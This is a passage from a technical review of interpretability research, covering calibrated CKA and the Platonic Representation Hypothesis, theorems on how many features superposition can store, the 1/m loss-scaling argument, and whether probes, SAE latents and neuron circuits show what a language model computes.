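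5. Sort the original score and the shuffled ones together. The threshold τ is the score 95% of the way up, which is the 191st of 201.
6. Report the calibrated score, (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

Shuffling leaves each model's width, depth and distribution of activations unchanged, so τ includes the effects of all three. In the example with a true CKA of 0.25, τ would be about 0.80 and the calibrated score would be (0.85 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 0.25, the correct value.

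The inputs must be interchangeable for this to work. If the rows are tokens from the same documents, researchers have to preserve the dependence between tokens when they shuffle, for example by moving whole documents of equal length.

The null hypothesis is that the two models' activations are unrelated, so rejecting it does not show that training made them similar. Two untrained language models might also pass the test, because both give similar vectors to captions that share words. Calibrated CKA stayed at zero when Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through unrelated random networks, but those inputs had none of the structure of text.

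### Global similarity and shared neighbours

The team then repeated the 2024 experiment with 12 language models and 17 image models. For each similarity measure, they calculated how strongly the scores of the 204 pairs correlated with the language models' performance ranking.

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a formula that corrects for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
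| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that the convergence found with global measures such as CKA largely disappears, while agreement on local neighbourhoods remains. They propose an Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships.

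Although the trend largely disappears, all 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than shuffled data, even by global measures. The evidence against a trend in ordinary CKA is also weaker than the conclusion suggests. With only 12 language models, a correlation of 0.45 is compatible with zero, but also with a fairly strong trend. Bias-corrected CKA provides better evidence that little of the trend remains.

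Gröger and colleagues also argue that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart they are. They replaced the inner products in CKA with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which counts only very close inputs when σ is small. At σ = 0.1, most pairs of models were no more similar than chance. But this test may have been unable to detect similarity. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports that among 1,024 Wikipedia images, an image and its nearest neighbour have an average cosine similarity of 0.80 in the image model DINOv2. If activations have length 1, the squared distance is 0.40 and the formula gives the pair a weight of about two billionths, so each image effectively counts as similar only to itself, whichever model produced the activations.

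*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) disputes the emphasis on local structure. Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA uses all pairs of inputs and requires the sizes of their inner products to match. The paper separates these two properties and finds that agreement on relations between inputs extends to global structure. Convergence weakens, both locally and globally, as the comparison requires closer agreement on distances.

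Defenders of the original hypothesis can reply that its main evidence never depended on CKA. Huh and colleagues found only a "very weak trend" with CKA, which is partly why they chose nearest neighbours. They argued that it may not matter whether models agree on exactly how similar unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Calibration barely changes their nearest-neighbour trend. Gröger and colleagues describe their own hypothesis as a refinement of the original, because models that shared global geometry would also share neighbourhoods.

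### From 1,024 images to 15 million

Larger samples pose a more serious challenge to the nearest-neighbour evidence. When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 10 but searched for neighbours in larger collections, the score for DINOv2 and a language model with 3 billion parameters fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

The score on 1,024 pairs measured a different quantity from the score on 15 million, because both used the ten nearest neighbors. Among 1,024 images, the ten nearest are the closest 1%, while among 15 million they are the closest 0.00007%. In a small collection, the only other picture of a car may be a near neighbor for both models. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbor may be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that mentions the same make. When Koepke and colleagues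 kept k at 1% of the inputs as the collection grew, the score stayed stable.

A score of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but most of the remaining matches in the largest collections were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to remove. With a million pairs, the trend with language-model performance also disappeared at k = 10, but it returned when k covered 1% of the pairs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that images and text share coarse categories, but that there is no evidence of convergence on fine detail.

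*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the fall is at least partly an effect of scale, because each input's nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger collection. This is correct, and any two models that differ at all should eventually disagree about very close neighbours. But scale does not explain why models of the same type agreed so much better. In the same large collections, pairs of language models or pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62.

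Results from newer models also count against the original claim. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that alignment with DINOv2 levelled off among those that did best on tests of reasoning and knowledge. On two measures closer to next-word prediction, the earlier upward trend partly continued.

For theories of language models, agreement between language models matters more than agreement with image models, and the evidence for it is stronger. Across six language models from different families, the distances between captions for images of the same category had rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But all six models received the same words, and comparing them with untrained networks would show how much of the agreement comes from the words alone.

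### The same features in different directions

Low similarity can be misleading too. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa et al., 2026) shows that two models with exactly the same features can look different because they represent those features along different directions.

Suppose both models represent the same F independent, equally strong features as unit vectors in d dimensions. The inner product of two activations then depends on which features are present and how much their directions overlap. With enough inputs, CKA becomes the cosine similarity between the two models' tables of these overlaps.

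Each table has F diagonal entries equal to 1, because every feature overlaps fully with itself. If the directions are random, the other F² or so entries have a mean square of 1/d. These entries are unrelated between the models and cancel on average when one multiplies the two tables entry by entry, so only the diagonal contributes to the numerator:

CKA ≈ F / (F + F²/d) = d / (d + F)

This value is 0.13 for a width of 2,304 and 16,000 features. Unlike the baseline for unrelated models, it doesn't depend on the number of inputs. With more inputs, unrelated models therefore stop looking similar, but identical features still look different.

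CKA can also rank pairs of models in the wrong order. If two models of width 8,192 each have 16,000 features but share only half of them, their expected CKA is 0.5 × 8,192/(8,192 + 16,000) = 0.17, which is higher than the 0.13 for the models of width 2,304 that share all their features. Liu and colleagues found such reversals in simulations. They also suggest that larger models may look more alike because they compress their features less. By the same formula, widening two models that share all their features from 2,304 to 8,192 raises their expected CKA from 0.13 to 0.34.

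Superposition should disturb neighbourhoods less. A random projection to 2,304 dimensions typically changes the squared distance between two inputs by about 3%, so it preserves neighbours that are clearly closer than other inputs. Liu and colleagues expect this to help explain why local agreement remains after calibration, but they have not analysed local measures formally.

The figures above probably exaggerate the problem for real models. Some features are much stronger or more common than others, and many occur together, so CKA has more shared structure to detect. Networks with similar training may also learn related directions instead of independent ones.

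The proposed solution is to compare features instead of activations. In simulations with known features, Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on the compressed activations and recovered much of the lost similarity, provided the features were sparse enough. They then trained SAEs on pairs of image models, DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of layers, one model's latents predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did.

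This last result is weaker evidence for superposition. Liu and colleagues trained the two SAEs jointly, partly to reconstruct each model's activations from the other's latents. The SAEs also had twice as many latents as there were activation entries. A nonlinear encoder trained this way could beat a linear prediction from raw activations even if neither model used superposition. Training each SAE separately would be a better test, although SAEs trained on the same activations with different seeds already differ in many of their latents.

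### Universal neurons

One can also ask whether individual neurons recur in different models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee and colleagues studied GPT-2 models trained from five different random initialisations. They ran the models on the same 100 million tokens and calculated the correlation ρ(i, j) between the activations of every neuron i in one model and every neuron j in another. For each neuron, they then computed an excess correlation:

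excess(i) = average over the other models of [max ρ(i, j) − max ρ̄(i, j)]

Both maxima are taken over all neurons j of the other model. The baseline ρ̄ is the correlation after randomly rotating the neurons within each layer of that model. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, and 1 to 5% of neurons met this criterion. Many of these had simple roles, such as responding to a particular token or to the position in the text.

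The baseline is necessary even though chance correlations are tiny with so many tokens. Many directions in a layer partly track common properties of text, so a neuron will have a fairly good match even among random directions. The rotated baseline includes such matches and repeats the search for the best one, much as permutation calibration repeats the search over layers.

A high excess correlation therefore shows that training tends to assign some features to single neurons, whatever the initial weights. When the excess correlation is low, the other models may still represent the feature but spread it over several neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words in their earlier work. A search for one-to-one matches would then miss it. The five models also shared an architecture and training data, so the 1 to 5% figure is weak evidence about whether neurons recur in models from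 different developers.

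## Do models match the quantitative predictions of superposition?

Theories of superposition predict how many features fit into a given width and how fast a model's loss falls as it gets wider. The predictions about the number of features are theorems about idealised activations. Researchers have compared the predictions about loss with language models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

### Storing features and reading them out

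In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Suppose there are n possible features, at most k of them are active in any text, and each has a strength fᵢ between −1 and 1. Linear representation is the familiar claim that the activation x is a sum of the features' representation vectors a₁, …, aₙ, weighted by these strengths. Linear accessibility means that every feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose inner product with the activation gives the feature's strength, up to an error ε:

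|bᵢ·x − fᵢ| < ε

Accessibility matters because the next layer usually begins with a linear function, so it can use an accessible feature at once.

Without the second requirement, the width d only has to grow in proportion to k log(n/k), a classical result from compressed sensing, but recovering the features then takes a nonlinear algorithm. Garg and colleagues proved that linear readout requires a width of at least order (k²/log k) log(n/k), and that order k² log n is enough. The required width therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of active features but only with the logarithm of the total number, so a layer can still hold exponentially many features if few are active at once.

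To prove that k² log n is enough, one can choose the directions at random, with every entry equal to 1/√d or −1/√d, and use the same vector to represent and to read a feature. The chance that two such vectors overlap by more than μ is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is at most n²e^(−dμ²/2). If no pair does, the k active features together disturb a reading by less than kμ. Setting μ = ε/k keeps the error below ε, and the construction succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ if

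d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln n + ln(1/δ))

The proof that a smaller width fails has to cover every possible choice of directions. The inner products bᵢ·aⱼ form an n × n table whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most d. A theorem by Noga Alon implies that a large table like this with low rank cannot have only small entries off the diagonal. Garg and colleagues applied it to every sufficiently large subset of the features to show that each contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result from graph theory, then implies that so many pairs interfere this much that at least one feature receives interference from at least 2k others. The interference from at least k of these has the same sign, so the error exceeds ε on a text in which those k are active together.

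For realistic numbers, the guarantee requires very many dimensions. With a million features, an allowed error of 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the random construction needs 25,789 dimensions for 10 active features. For 80 active features it needs 1.65 million, which makes it useless, because a million dimensions are enough to give every feature its own perpendicular direction. The lower bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a comparable figure for the smallest possible width.

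### Most texts instead of all texts

A language model does not have to read every conceivable combination of features correctly. In *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, Vompa (2026) considered one fixed set of k active features and directions drawn at random. The interference terms then have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with √k instead of k. Without other noise, all n readings are accurate with probability at least 1 − δ if

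d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

The table compares the two formulas for a million features, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01.

| Active features | Width sufficient for every combination | Width sufficient for a given combination, with 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,321 | 459 |
| 10 | 25,789 | 1,529 |
| 80 | 1.65 million | 12,233 |

At the width of Gemma-2-2B (2,304), the first formula covers two active features and the second covers 15. Neither covers 80, although the noise on a typical feature would then be only about 0.19, because all million readings have to be accurate at once. The largest of a million random errors is about five times the typical one, so a few absent features would seem to be present at almost full strength. This might not harm the model if later layers never use those readings, but it would mislead anyone who used linear probes to list the active features.

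Activation data could test several assumptions behind the second formula, including the assumption that feature directions are unrelated to which features occur together. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions. This overlap may help the model read both, but it makes "Christmas in July" harder to represent. Researchers could measure whether the overlap between labelled features depends on how often those features occur together.

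The formulas also measure error relative to the strongest possible feature. If a feature is only a tenth as strong as the maximum, an error of half its strength corresponds to ε = 0.05, and the required width is 100 times larger than for a feature at maximum strength. Activations can show whether this matters, and some coefficients in Vompa's SAEs for Qwen3-4B were extremely strong.

The number of active features is harder to measure. In a TopK SAE, the researcher chooses the number of active latents, K, so K is not an estimate of how many features are active in the model. The total number of features, n, is also unknown, but it matters less because it enters only through a logarithm. Vompa says that the connection between these guarantees and how language models work remains speculative.

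It is also unclear whether models rely on linear readout. Vompa compared a TopK SAE, which selects its latents in one step, with an SAE that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each contribution before choosing the next. Replacing Qwen3-4B's activations with the reconstructions raised the model's loss by 0.100 for the TopK SAE and 0.041 for the sequential one. The smaller increase is compatible with a single linear readout missing some features. However, Vompa's own iterative method, which adjusts all the latents together, raised the loss by 0.132 after 16 steps, so iteration alone does not explain the improvement. The SAEs were also trained on only about ten million activations, all from simple children's stories.

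### Overlap is not always interference

The capacity theorem complicates the measurement of feature directions. Another feature j disturbs the reading of feature i through the inner product bᵢ·aⱼ, where bᵢ is the probe vector for feature i and aⱼ is the representation vector of feature j. This can be very different from aᵢ·aⱼ, the overlap between the two features' representation vectors.

Garg and colleagues show this with a simple construction. Start with nearly perpendicular unit vectors cᵢ, and take two further vectors u and v that are nearly perpendicular to all of them and to each other. Then set

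aᵢ = cᵢ + 3u
bᵢ = cᵢ + 3v

Any two representation vectors now have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two probe vectors. Yet bᵢ·aᵢ is still about 1 and bᵢ·aⱼ is about 0, so linear readout works well. A feature's own representation and probe vectors have a cosine of only 0.1. This arrangement requires long vectors. If all the vectors had lengths close to 1, each feature's two vectors would have to nearly coincide, and vectors of different features would have to be nearly perpendicular.

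The same distinction applies to an SAE, whose encoder reads latents and whose decoder represents them. Calculating overlaps only from the decoder may therefore overestimate or underestimate the interference in the model.

### Why the loss might fall as 1/m

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, by Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), derives a prediction that researchers can compare with ordinary language models. The paper writes the width as m and starts from the 2022 toy model, with features active at different frequencies p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ pₙ. An active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2, so its mean square is 4/3.

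Under weak superposition, the network represents the m most common features perfectly and drops the rest. Each dropped feature costs its mean square whenever it is active, so the loss is

L = (4/3)(pₘ₊₁ + pₘ₊₂ + … + pₙ)

How the loss falls with the width m depends entirely on the feature frequencies. If pᵢ is proportional to i^−α with α above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, the loss is proportional to m^−(α−1). For α = 1.2, doubling the width lowers the loss by only 13%. If the frequencies fall exponentially with i, the loss falls exponentially with m.

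Under strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between them. The squared coordinates of a random unit vector in m dimensions add up to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/m. If we point the first axis along another feature, the first coordinate is the overlap with that feature, so the mean squared overlap of two random unit vectors is 1/m.

Now suppose that only feature j is active, with strength v. The reading of another feature i is

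ReLU(v Wᵢ·Wⱼ + b)

and the interference v Wᵢ·Wⱼ is typically about v/√m. A bias of b = −c/√m, with c equal to a few units, removes almost all of it. The same bias lowers the correct reading of feature j by c/√m, which costs c²/m in squared error. Any interference that gets through the ReLU also contributes an error of order 1/m. The loss is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and doubling the width halves it. The frequencies affect c, and therefore the size of the loss, but hardly affect its dependence on width.

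This argument is a sketch, since Liu and colleagues did not solve for the best weights and biases. They tested it by training networks with widths from 8 to 1,024 on 10,240 features. To obtain strong superposition, they modified the training rule to push every feature vector towards length 1. The loss then fell as a power of network width, with exponents of 1.01 ± 0.05, 1.0 ± 0.1 and 0.89 ± 0.05 for exponential, power-law and linearly declining feature frequencies, respectively. Under weak superposition, the loss followed a power law only when the feature frequencies did.

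The prediction fails if frequencies are very unequal. At most about m²/2 vectors can all have the same small overlap, so when there are more features, the rarest ones may be squeezed together. In the worst case, their contribution to the loss falls as m^(−2(α − 1)). In the experiments, the exponent of the loss was close to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). This is surprising because in a sum of two power laws, the one that falls more slowly eventually dominates, so one would expect the smaller exponent. Liu and colleagues suggest that training shifts the balance between common and rare features, but they describe the rule as an observation and cannot predict exactly where the change occurs.

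### The test on four model families

To apply the toy model to language models, Liu and colleagues treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and the token's output vector as the feature's direction. The last layer has one output vector Wᵢ per token, and the inner product of Wᵢ with the final activation gives that token's score. The test therefore used published weights and measured losses but no recorded activations.

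Liu and colleagues analyzed models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They concluded that the models were in strong superposition because none of the output vectors had near-zero length and there were far more tokens than dimensions. Token frequencies followed a power law with α close to 1, in the range where the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m. The mean squared overlaps of the output vectors were roughly 1/m, although they call these data "quite noisy" and did not fit a line to them.

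For the losses, they ran each model on about 20 million tokens from each of four text collections and fitted

L = C/m^a + L₀

with the same C and a for all models, and a separate constant L₀ for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They also inferred an exponent for Chinchilla, a set of models that Google DeepMind trained to study scaling. Loss falls with the number of parameters N to the power −0.35, and N grows with width to the power 2.52. Multiplying 0.35 by 2.52 gives an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for how loss falls with width. Both results are close to 1, far above the very small exponent that weak superposition would produce if α is close to 1.

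That comparison depends on tokens being the right features. If the features that limit the loss are more abstract and have frequencies with α = 1.9, weak superposition also predicts an exponent of 0.9. We cannot rule this out from token counts, because nobody has a complete list of a model's features or knows how often they occur.

Liu and colleagues also had to adapt the derivation, because language models do not minimise squared error. They assumed that the final activation points exactly along the output vector of the correct token. For small overlaps, the part of the usual prediction loss that depends on width is then approximately proportional to the sum of the squared overlaps. Measuring the cosine between each recorded final activation and the output vector of the next token would test the assumed alignment directly. When several continuations are plausible, as after "I like", the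 activation probably lies between their output vectors.

### Random vectors pass the overlap test

The overlap result is weaker evidence than it may seem, because random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/m at every width. The lowest possible value is only slightly smaller. Let G be the n × n table of inner products of n unit vectors. Its eigenvalues add up to n, and at most m of them are above zero, so their squares add up to at least n²/m. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared entries of G. Subtracting the n diagonal entries and dividing by the number of the others gives

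mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

For 50,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, the minimum mean squared overlap is 0.000224 and the random value is 0.000244, so even a perfect arrangement would be only 8% lower than chance. With over a billion pairs, sampling error would not hide this gap, but other structure easily could. For example, a shared component that added 0.016 to every pair's cosine would double the mean squared overlap.

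Finding values near 1/m rules out some possibilities, such as all the output vectors being crowded into a small part of the space. But a model with random weights also produces values near 1/m. It would also count as strongly superposed, because it has more tokens than dimensions and none of its output vectors has length zero. If it gives every token roughly the same probability, its loss is about ln 50,000 = 10.8 at any width. Small overlaps are therefore not enough to make the loss fall.

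The theory does not require the learned vectors to overlap less than random ones on average, since random overlaps already lead to the 1/m law. Measuring the overlaps tests only a premise of the argument, so the claim that interference causes the loss needs other evidence.

In the toy model, the spread of the overlaps was more informative than their mean. Liu and colleagues found that the overlaps among strongly represented features usually varied much less than those of random vectors, unless the frequencies were very unequal. It would be easy to make the same comparison in language models, preferably using random vectors with the same covariance as the real vectors.

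### The fitted constant

Each L₀ stands for the loss an infinitely wide model of that family would have on that text. Nobody can measure it, and changing it changes the best-fitting exponent.

The four GPT-2 models have widths of 768, 1,024, 1,280 and 1,600. If a curve with exponent 1 and a curve with exponent 0.5 are both fitted to pass through the losses at the smallest and largest widths, they differ at the two middle widths by less than 5% of the total fall in loss. For OPT, whose widths range from 768 to 9,216, the curves differ by up to 14%. Most of the information about the exponent must therefore come from the families with a wide range of widths.

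The uncertainty of ±0.04 may also be too small. A model's four losses are not independent, because a model that is unusually good for its width will probably do well on all four text collections. Leaving out one family at a time would show how much the exponent depends on each one.

### Depth grows along with width

Wider models are usually deeper. The parameter count of a transformer is roughly proportional to m²ℓ, where ℓ is the number of blocks. If it grows as m^2.52, as in Chinchilla, depth grows as m^0.52. The exponents of 0.91 and 0.88 therefore describe the combined effect of width and depth. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that well-designed models balance the loss from limited width against the loss from limited depth, so both should fall at a similar rate. But they do not know how the loss depends on depth.

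In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of width and depth. They fitted about 200 results from the Chinchilla models with one term for width, one for depth, one for the amount of training data and a constant. The exponent was 0.98 ± 0.08 for width and 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth. This is better evidence for the 1/m law than the original fit, although they assumed that the effects of width and depth are additive.

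Their explanation for the depth term does draw on activations. In Pythia models, most of the middle layers turned the residual stream by similarly small angles, and the average angle was roughly inversely proportional to depth. Successive updates were only weakly correlated. The researchers infer that many layers make similar estimates with different errors, and that these errors partly cancel. According to *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026), the similarity between layers remained unexplained.

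Liu and Gore (2026) go further in *Neural Scaling Universality*, a position paper which argues that the exponents are the same for a wide range of data and architectures:

L = A/τ^(1/3) + B/m + C/ℓ + L₀

Here τ measures training time, and only the coefficients A, B and C depend on the details. At the best shape for a given number of parameters, the width term is twice as large as the depth term. If width and depth both have an exponent of 1 and depth grows as m^0.52, a fit to width alone should give an exponent of about (2 × 1 + 0.52)/3 = 0.84 near that shape. The measured 0.88 ± 0.06 is compatible with 0.84, but other combinations of width and depth exponents would give the same number.

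Liu and Gore's fits agree well with the formula, but they concede that the evidence from Pythia is less conclusive for width and depth than for training time. In Farseer, another model family they examined, width and depth grow in exact proportion, so no fit can separate their effects. The strongest support again comes from Chinchilla, the source of the earlier exponents of 0.88 and 0.98. Because these analyses share much of their data, they should not count as three independent confirmations.

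A cleaner experiment would vary width while keeping depth fixed. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) comes close by comparing 152 language-model shapes at twelve fixed parameter counts. It relates each model's loss to how much its responses to different inputs overlap. Models like these would be a good starting point for testing the 1/m law, although those in the range the paper highlights have only 10 to 50 million parameters.

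### Other routes to the same curve

Even a well-measured exponent of 1 would not show that superposition is the cause. Liu and colleagues mention an earlier theory in which many parts of a network do the same task with independent errors, so averaging over m of them divides the squared error by m. Statistical learning theory gives the same exponent when the dataset is fixed and the model becomes very large. Liu and colleagues argue that both accounts apply mainly to models with more capacity than their data require, which is probably not true of most language models. This is a reasonable argument for preferring superposition, but it relies on assumptions about the models rather than on the fitted curve.

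The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. It accepts that the measurements support a particular interpretation of the output layer, but says they "do not identify the mechanism of loss scaling throughout the network". It recommends testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change.

### Phases of superposition

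The 1/m law also requires the network to represent all its features. *Emergent phases of superposition* works out when this happens in the toy model. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width, while the interference from representing it shrinks as the width grows. When E of n equally common features are active on average, the balance tips at a critical width of about

m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

up to a constant factor of order 1. Below this width, the network leaves some features out. The loss there is roughly proportional to E and falls only slowly with width. Well above it, the network represents every feature, and the average loss per feature is approximately

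L ≈ (2σ²E²/(mn)) ln(n/E)

where σ² is the variance of an active feature's strength. This is the 1/m law again, but the loss now grows with the square of E. Liu and colleagues had found that the loss was roughly proportional to E. Their networks had only 1,000 features, with about 1 to 7.5 active on average, so they may not have been far enough above the critical width to show the difference.

It is unclear whether real models are wider or narrower than the critical width. With a million features, of which 80 are active, the formula gives a critical width of about 750, well below the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. With 300 active features, it gives about 2,400, just above Gemma's width. The unknown constant could change either figure, and real features are neither equally common nor independent. The paper cites one experiment that suggests a critical width exists in practice. When Sarkar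 and Deka trained narrow models to imitate a language model, the loss stopped falling at a level that they attributed to discarded features.

The toy model makes a more useful prediction, that common features take up more of the space than rare ones. For feature i, the squared overlaps with all other features add up to about 1/hᵢ, where hᵢ is the number of dimensions that the network effectively gives it. Randomly placed vectors would give every feature about m/n dimensions, whatever its frequency. If a trained network's common features have less interference than its rare ones, the mean squared overlap could still be close to 1/m, but the geometry would not look random.

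The theory has only been worked out for moderate differences in feature frequency, and *Emergent phases of superposition* leaves open whether it holds for other architectures and losses. The paper suggests using SAEs to test more of the theory's predictions in language models. Rare features would be a problem for such a test because SAEs learn their directions less accurately, and these errors could look like extra interference.

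### A test on activations

Using labelled features would avoid that problem. Researchers could choose a few hundred properties with very different frequencies, such as particular compound words, names and languages, and collect the same number of examples of each. They would then use the same text to train language models that differ only in width, say 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Training with several random seeds at each width would show how much the results vary between runs.

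Researchers would fit a probe for each property at a middle layer, using half of the documents. They would then apply each probe to texts in the other half that lack the property. The correct reading for these texts is zero, so the variance of the readings measures interference directly, without assuming that representation and probe vectors coincide. If the number and strength of active features stay the same, strong superposition predicts that this variance halves each time the model's width doubles, and that it is lower for common properties than for rare ones. Repeating the analysis on untrained models, and with random vectors of matching covariance in place of the probes, would show how much of either pattern arises without learning.

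Testing whether interference raises the loss requires an intervention. In texts where a property is absent, researchers could subtract the false reading from the activation and run the rest of the model. If this kind of interference causes errors, the loss should fall slightly, and by less in wider models. As a control, they could subtract vectors of the same length in random directions. The effect of one property will be tiny, so they would have to correct many properties at once and use whole documents to estimate the uncertainty. If the loss didn't fall, the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers may already filter out small amounts of interference, as the biases do in the toy model. But if the loss fell as predicted at all three widths and the control had no such effect, that would be much stronger evidence for superposition than another exponent close to 1.

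## Does structure in activations show what a network computes?

A probe can read a property from a layer even if no later layer uses that property. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a minimal example. A layer outputs two numbers that are always equal, and the rest of the network reads only the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, but raising that number alone doesn't change the output. Because the two numbers are equal on every text, recording more activations can't show which one the network uses. Researchers can find out only by intervening or by looking at the weights.

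### Backup pathways

Interventions have the opposite weakness, because self-repair can hide a component that the network does use. Suppose component A normally adds 1 to the score of the correct answer, and a backup component B adds 0.7 times the amount by which A falls short of 1. Normally there is no shortfall, so B adds nothing. If researchers set A to zero, B adds 0.7 and the score falls by only 0.3, so A looks less than a third as important as it normally is. If they set only B to zero, the score doesn't change. To measure A's full contribution, they have to set A to zero while holding B at its normal output, which is called clamping.

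Two scores for circuits help to expose such backups. Let m be some measure of the behaviour, such as the score of the correct answer:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m with nothing active) / (m of the full model − m with nothing active)

completeness = (m with only the circuit switched off − m with nothing active) / (m of the full model − m with nothing active)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. In the example, a circuit that contains only A has a faithfulness of 1, because A alone supplies the full score. Its completeness is 0.7, because B takes over when A is off. Someone who checked only faithfulness would miss B.

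### Circuits made of neurons

Researchers who build circuits from SAE latents usually assume that single neurons are poor units for describing a computation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on Llama 3.1 8B. The task was to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, for example after "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence templates, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 other pairs to evaluate it. They estimated how much each neuron or latent contributed to the difference between the scores of the two verb forms. They then kept the units with the largest contributions and replaced every other unit's activation with its average.

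Earlier comparisons treated the entries of the MLP's output vector as its neurons. Arora and colleagues instead used the values just after the MLP's nonlinear function, before the final matrix mixes them. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller, probably because each neuron affects all 4,096 entries of the output, so its effect appears there as thousands of small changes. The nonlinear function also acts on each neuron separately, which can lead training to favor computations that use individual neurons.

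The remaining gap between neurons and SAE latents came from the method of estimating their contributions. The usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs, and its estimates can be noisy in deep networks. RelP instead treats the nonlinear parts of the network as fixed multipliers for a given input and needs only one backward pass. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly as few units as a circuit of SAE latents needed. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons at every token. The comparison also favored the SAEs, since their whole reconstruction error could count as a single unit in the circuit.

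If two descriptions of a computation are equally small and accurate, their size is not evidence that either uses the network's own units. This removes an argument for SAE latents, but it doesn't establish that neurons are the right units. A neuron in the circuit may respond to unrelated phrases in other texts, as many neurons for compound words do. Verb agreement is a simple task, and a list of neurons doesn't explain how they interact. When Arora and colleagues started from the top 1,000 neurons and removed connections between them, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

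They also studied questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the chat version of the model. They traced 257 neurons with large contributions and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing any group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and suppressing "Texas" made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the activation of one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 questions. These interventions are good evidence that the neurons matter. The division into six groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers chose the 23 neurons partly for their descriptions.

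### Do feature scores predict the effects of interventions?

People who use SAEs often choose latents whose activations track a behaviour and then steer or remove those latents to change it. Guo and colleagues asked whether the scores used for the choice predict the result of the change. Let F(H) be the log-probability of the correct answer as a function of the activations H, and let Δ(H) be the change that an intervention makes. For small changes, the average effect is

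α = average of Δ(H)·∇F(H)

where the gradient ∇F comes from one backward pass through the network. A purely observational prediction, ρ, instead fits a straight line between the strength of a latent and the output across prompts, and reads the effect from its slope. The two predictions differ by

ρ − α = slope error + omitted-variable error − covariance of edit and sensitivity

The slope error occurs when the output is a curved function of the activations, because the line across prompts then has a different slope from the function at each prompt. The omitted-variable error occurs when a latent varies together with something the intervention does not change, like the two equal numbers above. The covariance between a latent's strength and its gradient matters for rare latents. Suppose a latent's strength and the output's gradient with respect to it are both 1 on 1% of prompts and 0 elsewhere.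 Removing the latent lowers the output by 0.01 on average, but multiplying its average strength by the average gradient would predict a fall of only 0.0001.

Guo and colleagues also prove that recordings of natural prompts generally cannot determine α. Adding to F a linear function of any direction in which the recorded activations never vary gives a new function with the same output on every recorded prompt but a different response to an edit along that direction. The argument is strongest for small samples. Each group in their evaluation had at most 11 prompts, so its activations differed in at most ten directions out of thousands. A billion tokens would cover far more directions, but latents that nearly always occur together would still get similar scores if researchers scored them one at a time, even if only one affected the output.

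The experiments covered four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and subtracting numbers. The first column of results in this table compares predicted effects for latents chosen by FDFI, an importance score that allows for dependence between latents. The other two show how often each prediction had the right sign when removing a single latent changed the output.

| Model | Gradient prediction as a share of the observational one (median) | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, observational |
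|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

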